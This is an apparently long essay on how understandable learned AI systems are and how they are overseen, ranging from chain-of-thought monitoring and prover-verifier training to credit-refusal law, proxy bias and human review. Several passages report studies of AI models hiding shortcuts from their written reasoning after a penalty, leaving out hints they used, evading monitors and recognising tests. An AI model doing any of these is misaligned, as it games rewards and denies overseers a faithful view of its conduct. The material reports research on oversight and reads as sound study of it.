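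There may also be no explanation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested several small changes to the transformer and found that some improved it. He gave no reason in his paper, and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Many large language models now use one of those changes.

The only part of the third premise that still holds is that a stated idea gives other people something to test. Santurkar and colleagues could design their experiment because Ioffe and Szegedy had proposed an explanation. A program such as c14 comes with no explanation, so Herrmann and Pallez had to form their own hypotheses before they could test any. A language model that proposes a rule can also supply an explanation, but someone still has to test that explanation in the same way.

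### Whether the tools keep pace

The fourth premise is hard to test because nobody has a common measure for how difficult systems are to understand and how powerful the tools for understanding them are. The gap does seem to have widened for learned optimizers. In 2020, researchers found that small learned optimizers used momentum and clipping. VeLO, which appeared two years later, takes far more kinds of input, and nobody has explained it as fully.

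For large language models, the easiest source of information has been the *chain of thought*, the text they write while working on a problem. OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but its more recent study is less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make this text less useful, namely solving problems without writing out the steps and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better tend to be better at solving problems without written steps, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI accepts that these are imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

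Inc. Russia also reports that models in the study with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading a monitor. It describes an earlier finding that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a reason to prefer the larger one.

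Human designers sometimes put performance ahead of legibility themselves, without an automated search. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change to the architecture of OpenAI's models that lets them do more computation before writing each piece of their reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but may make their reasoning less transparent.

The written reasoning was also never a full record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which models received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a newer British test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also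 saw the full reasoning. A plausible account of an action can evidently make a monitor less likely to flag it, though OpenAI hasn't explained the result or said how many records were involved, and in other studies the reasoning helped the monitor.

Tools for looking inside models have improved in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which use one model to turn a network's internal signals into a short text and another to turn that text back into signals. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt signals match the originals. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that its situation might be artificial, but the translation of its signals included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most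 of the 16, its written reasoning almost never mentioned one.

This improves on labelling features one at a time. But the reward measures how well the signals can be rebuilt from the text, not whether a person would draw the right conclusion from it, so researchers still have to check a translation by changing the signals and watching what the model does. The fourth premise looks true of written reasoning and uncertain for internal tools, which are improving while the models they are used on change quickly.

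### Training a model to be easier to check

The first premise would stop being true if training rewarded legibility as well as performance. After Kirchner and colleagues had shown how training for correct answers alone made solutions hard to check, they tried to prevent it with a game between two language models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* judges whether they are correct. Each round works like this:

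1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, with the right answers as labels.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. A sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

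The version that worked best put being convincing ahead of being correct. Suppose a helpful prover writes several solutions to one problem. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average earns 0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score earns −0.8. Any solution scoring below average earns −1, even if correct. A version that put correctness first did worse, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

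Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as powerful as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was much better at maths than the original model, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged its work as accurately as they had judged the original's. However, its accuracy improved only about half as much as it had with training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

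Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method reduced accuracy more than necessary because one model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee therefore trained one model only to solve problems, then trained a translator to turn each solution into one that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of Kirchner's method. They used a small, older model, and suggest that Kirchner's method may also have done worse because its prover had to write its proof without reasoning first.

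This avoids the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. The translator also only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so it could write a clear proof that has nothing to do with how the solver got there. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a valid proof is enough. It would matter to a refused borrower, who wants to know the lender's model's actual reasons for refusing the loan, not just a good argument for refusing it.

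In these experiments, legibility means only that a person in a hurry can tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments also used just one kind of problem, with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues point out that some skills, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words at all.

### A penalty on the wrong text

In October 2026, Google described what happened when a training run put pressure on a model's reasoning by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In a small run that was not part of any released model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

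| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the first row is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change, although this was one small run.

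An invented example shows why this would happen. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1. Honest work passes 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 1. If writing about a shortcut is penalised by 0.5, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5 but one it doesn't mention still earns 1, so training will favour the unmentioned shortcut. Now suppose instead that a separate check catches 80% of shortcuts, mentioned or not, and deducts 1 for each one caught. Any shortcut then earns 0.2 on average, which makes honest work the best choice.

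In both Google's accident and the prover-verifier game, training influenced what the model wrote. In the game, though, the researchers knew the right answer to every problem, so they could use convincing wrong solutions to train a better verifier. Google's penalty depended on the words themselves, so a model could avoid it by leaving them out. The texts also had different purposes, since a valid proof is useful wherever it came from, while written reasoning is useful to a monitor only as evidence of what the model is doing.

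A third experiment suggests that the source of truth matters more than whether training is applied to the reasoning. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe training models to admit when a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, has influenced their answer. The researchers had planted the cues, so they knew when the models should admit this. The models still learned to exploit cues, but they almost always said so, while models with standard training usually did not.

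Less training pressure on a model's reasoning may also do less damage to people's ability to monitor it. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models and found no clear loss in how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Google's policy is to avoid the risk. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it does not train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal.

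Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that pressure on a model's reasoning might lead it to hide its intentions, which is one reason they suggested training a separate translator. But training a translator to report the real reasons for a decision would require examples in which people already knew those reasons. Researchers can plant a cue in a prompt and reward a model for mentioning it, but they can't yet do the same for whatever the retinal networks detect, because nobody knows which explanations to reward.

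## Oversight when nobody chose the features

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must by law give refused applicants reasons, but nobody can train a model to report reasons that people don't know. A lender that uses a scorecard can give these reasons in a few seconds. When a model learns its features in training, the people who oversee the lender lose some control before a decision, after it, and when they ask who should be held responsible for it.

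### What an overseer loses

When a network learns its own features, an overseer can no longer reliably rule out a reason for a decision in advance. A manager who thinks a phone's battery level shouldn't affect loan decisions can leave it off a scorecard. But if a network reads raw data from the phone, the manager has to find out whether the network combines signals in a way that amounts to measuring battery level, and retraining may produce a different combination.

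Nobody may be able to explain a model's decision afterwards. In an essay from early 2016, the law professor Frank Pasquale quotes the chief executive of Affirm, a lending start-up, on why the company had made a particular loan: "I wouldn't know." The company's model had rated the borrower a good risk.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. In the Pew Research Center's *Theme 7* (2017), a collection of experts' comments, Tse-Sung Wu of the biotechnology company Genentech asked whether an algorithm's creator or its owner would be accountable for a wrong decision.

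A lender can be responsible for a model's decisions without knowing what the model has learned, just as a restaurant is responsible for making its customers ill even if nobody in the kitchen knows which ingredient did it. The lender still chose the data, the objective and the pass mark, and decided to use the model. But with a scorecard, somebody can also defend each entry as a fair reason to refuse a loan, whereas nobody has made that judgement about a feature that formed in training.

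### What the lender can truthfully say

Take the earlier network with the score 2 − 3h, where h is missed payments minus half the years in the job, and never below zero. It gave an applicant with one missed payment and six months in the job a 44% chance of repaying. If the lender requires at least 50%, it can truthfully say any of the following:

- Without the missed payment, the forecast would have been 88%.
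- With eight months in the job instead of six, the application would have succeeded.
- The model counts missed payments that a steady job does not make up for.

Somebody had to study the network to make the last statement. A lender can make the other two just by running the model again with different inputs, even if nobody understands the network.

These *what-if* answers have limits. They are useful only if the applicant can understand the input, and few applicants could make sense of "x4,812 was 0.3 too high". There may also be many possible answers. With 20 facts about a person, there are 190 pairs to change, and a lender that wants to avoid discussing missed payments could mention only the time in the job. A what-if also doesn't guarantee approval, since the lender may have retrained the model by the time the applicant has worked for eight months.

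### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons and describes two methods. One compares the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average among all applicants.

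With invented averages, the applicant who scored 60 on the lender's card would look like this:

| | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Average of people who just passed | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 33 | 17 | 26 |

Under the first method, the main reason is missed payments, where the applicant falls 10 points short. Under the second, it is income, where the gap is 8 points, compared with 6 for missed payments. So even a fully readable model doesn't always have a single main reason for a refusal. A notice can list several reasons, and this applicant would probably see both.

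According to the commentary, a lender's notice can list "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A machine-made feature with an understandable name might therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody knows why it predicts default.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, concluded that a lender must give applicants specific reasons for its decisions even when its model is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that a generic statement about failing the lender's own standards is not enough. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) noted that a lender may therefore break the law simply by using a model whose decisions it can't explain specifically. The circular also warned that post-hoc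 explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. This removed the official interpretation but not the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. A revised Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC, a consumer-law group, lists its three major changes, none of which concerns that duty. A lender using a model that cannot be explained therefore still runs a legal risk, but has less guidance on how to avoid it.

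### Explanation and oversight in the European Union

European data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that credit agencies only produce scores and banks make the decisions. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted the agencies' argument, a bank could have said that it didn't know how the score was produced, and the agency could have said that it hadn't refused anybody.

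In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

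An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers counted the same. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. A company must still explain its procedure, however complex it is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides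 how much the customer can see.

A lender can therefore probably comply without understanding its network, provided that the inputs have names and it reports the what-ifs honestly.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties shortly before they were due to start. The table gives the dates for credit scoring as they stand in December 2026.

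| Article | What it provides | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Lenders can interpret the system's output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system while it is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | People affected by a decision can get an explanation from the lender | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The EU AI Act's *Article 13* concerns the companies that use a system. The people it affects have a right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right applies even when the decision isn't fully automated.

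The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 86, so the article applies from the general start date in *Article 113*. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), so it is unclear whether an applicant could use the right before then. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, which is one reason AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects its practical effect to be limited.

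### Rebuilt protected attributes

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids a lender to hold against an applicant. Deleting it from the data is a sufficient precaution for a scorecard with three entries, but a system that finds its own features may be able to reconstruct the attribute from the remaining data.

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups of equal size. In past data, 20% of the first group and 10% of the second defaulted, perhaps because the first group had received worse terms. Nothing else in the data predicts default. A model that knows each person's group will forecast an average risk 10 percentage points higher for the first group.

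Now the lender deletes each applicant's group from the data but keeps some yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant shops at a particular chain. Each fact is true of 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and within each group the facts are independent. A model can predict an applicant's group, though not with certainty, by checking whether most of the facts are true of that applicant.

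| Number of facts | How often the guess is right | Gap in average forecast risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points |
| 25 | 85% | 4.8 points |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 points |

With 101 facts, deleting the attribute removes less than a tenth of the gap. Training moves the weights towards any combination of facts that tracks the group, because that improves the forecasts, so the model infers the group without anyone designing it to. Real facts overlap a good deal, so it would take more of them to have the same effect, but lenders can buy thousands.

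In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Engineers made it neutral towards such terms but couldn't rule out that it would find other substitutes for an applicant's sex. A substitute can be much harder to spot than a word, like whatever the networks used to recognise patients' race in X-rays.

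A more powerful model can also widen a gap without rebuilding group membership from other features. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared older and newer methods of predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the newer methods. The researchers attributed the changes mainly to the newer models' ability to fit more complicated relationships, rather than to the models working out who belonged to which group. Even if a lender could prevent all rebuilding, much of that difference might remain.

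### Four ways to limit what a model does

If deleting one column isn't enough, an overseer can restrict a wider set of inputs. Pasquale doesn't want health data in credit scoring, however complex the model is, and argues that people can check a list of data sources even if they can't follow the calculation. He accepts that proxies weaken this approach. Removing every proxy isn't realistic, because each fact in the example reveals very little by itself and legitimate features such as income also differ between groups.

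A lender can also fix the direction in which a feature counts. To guarantee that another missed payment never improves a score, the lender can have the training program hold the relevant weights on one side of zero. In the network above, missed payments can then only raise h, and h can only lower the score, though training still determines the size of the effect. The lender can again make this guarantee before seeing any data, but only for features whose right direction somebody knows, and a feature such as shopping at a particular chain has no right direction.

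Testing outcomes doesn't require knowing the features. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the second rate is 75% of the first. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. It is only a warning, because even a perfect forecast can fall below 80%. If 30% of one group and 10% of another would default, a lender that predicted every default would approve 70% and 90%, a ratio of 78%. When the test finds a gap, the lender can look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

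The lender also needs to know who belongs to which group, so it may have to collect the data it wants to keep out of the model. The AI Act now lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's new article leaves some of this testing to companies' discretion.

In the United States, the CFPB has moved away from outcome tests. Its revised Regulation B states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover *disparate impact*, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau had never taken that position in the Act's nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,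 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it remains unclear whether courts will agree.

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. This test is awkward to apply to features that nobody chose. In the example with 101 facts, the lender deleted the attribute in good faith, so an investigator could read every email in the company and find no intent to treat the groups differently.

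The last option is to require a model simple enough to read. A simple model can still discriminate, for instance by giving points for a postcode, but a regulator or an applicant can see that rule and object to it. Simple models lose little accuracy on well-organised data but probably lose a lot on photographs. Pasquale suggests a milder requirement: a bank that can't give customers a narrative account of its decisions would lose some government licences or privileges.

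| Approach | What people need to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict inputs | Which data to exclude | Combinations of permitted data that stand in for excluded data |
| Fix the direction of an effect | Which way each feature should count | Features with no name or no right direction |
| Test outcomes by group | Who belongs to which group | Mistakes about individuals, and groups that nobody compared |
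| Require a simple model | Which features to offer it | Proxies that look reasonable to the reader |

These approaches work better together. A lender could exclude health data from a loan model, require that additional missed payments never improve an applicant's score, and test the results by group, all without giving up much accuracy.

### What human reviewers catch

Many rules also rely on a person to check the system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what such people must be able to do under the AI Act: understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer.

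In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded from experimental evidence that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies assign them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for it. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's forecasts of whether defendants would reoffend made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and couldn't judge well how accurate they or the algorithm were.

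Those participants were not professionals, but later studies of medical staff found similar problems. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

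Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI diagnoses help clinicians. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. The explanations were heatmaps of the patients' X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
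|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 64.0% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a clue that the models were flawed. These were short online cases, and clinicians who use a tool every day might learn its weaknesses.

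Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Review may therefore work best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as the fact that an applicant's missed payment was the bank's mistake.

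A system that is rarely wrong is particularly difficult to improve. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects six of them but also reverses 2% of the 990 correct decisions will add about 20 new mistakes, raising the total from 10 to about 24. A lender can detect this only if it tracks overrides, and the law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing every one.

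Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should only require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in tests before using either.

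### Approving changes in advance

A reviewer who has learned a model's weaknesses may have to start again after the next update. Makers of medical software face a related problem in the United States, because a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI software, from December 2024, asks for:

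- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

For example, a program might detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from two types of camera. The plan might let the maker release a version retrained for a third type if it finds at least 90% of diseased eyes and clears at least 90% of healthy ones among 2,000 new patients, and does no worse on the older cameras. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The maker can't use the plan to start predicting heart attacks from the same photographs, because that would be a new purpose.

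The FDA approves the limits of the change and the test for it, so it doesn't have to know which features the next version will use. That is why the approach suits systems that find their own features. The AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

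In Europe, a high-risk system in use before its start date for the new duties is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Cooley notes that all of them apply after such a change. Retraining a lender's network on another month of loans probably wouldn't count, but letting a search program replace the network's architecture probably would. A lender whose system makes many small changes to itself may find it hard to tell when the design has changed significantly.

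Change plans could work fairly well for AI systems that redesign other AI systems within narrow limits. The lender could approve an update rule, a range of network designs and a set of tests, then let a program search within those limits. A method such as AutoAssumption, which changes one stated assumption at a time, would suit this approach particularly well because each change comes with a description.

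Testing many versions is a problem, though, because a bad version can pass by luck, just as a useless feature can. A 5% chance of passing by luck might be acceptable for one update a year, but a search program that tries 100 bad versions will almost certainly find one that passes. A second test on unused data would help, but the lender needs fresh data for every round, and a fast search could use it all up.

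General-purpose models fit the scheme much less well. A device has a stated purpose, so the FDA knows what to measure, but a language model may both write code and give medical advice. And nobody can list the planned changes in advance if the research is meant to discover them. AI systems already write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and if they also wrote the tests, a fault in the system could carry over into the tests meant to catch it. Unlike eye-disease software, some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

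A plan for such a model could still restrict the process. It might forbid the system from changing its own tests, require an outside evaluation after a certain amount of training, and require that the previous version be kept ready. These conditions would make an unexpected change easier to catch and reverse, but they couldn't guarantee what the new version would do.

### Drugs of unknown mechanism

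People who favour judging systems by their results often compare the systems to drugs. Aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years when John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation, and researchers still can't fully explain how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors prescribed both because patients got better. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI in much the same way, giving careful evidence of accuracy more weight than an explanation. Medical theories have often been wrong, so an untested treatment with a convincing mechanism can be more dangerous than a tested one that nobody can explain.

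The argument also applies to explanations of AI. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment would have been much better off with a test that exposed the biased models than with heatmaps. Regulators can test a system without understanding it and compare the results with those of human decision-makers, who can't always explain their decisions either.

But tests can miss rare failures. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing the harm entirely. By the usual rule of thumb, when a trial finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of people tested, here one in 1,000. Doctors keep reporting a drug's side effects after it is approved, and longer trials can reveal other risks. In 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, five years after its approval, when a trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and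 strokes.

A credit model can be harder to monitor than a drug, because wrongful refusals don't show up in the lender's records. Conditions can also change more quickly, because the lender retrains its model and applicants learn what raises their scores, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same and patients' bodies don't adapt to defeat it. Understanding how the model works would help, because it can suggest where to look for a failure before it harms anyone.

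Drugs and loan decisions also differ in what people are owed. A patient can usually refuse a treatment, and the treatment is meant to benefit them. A loan applicant can't opt out of a refusal, which may serve the lender even if it misjudges the applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people can't contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it.

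Suppose five of every 1,000 applicants have somebody else's missed payment on their record. A model could pass every accuracy test and treat each group equally, and those five people would still be wrongly refused loans. The lender has no reason to suspect an error, but the applicants would recognise it at once if somebody told them that a missed payment had counted against them.
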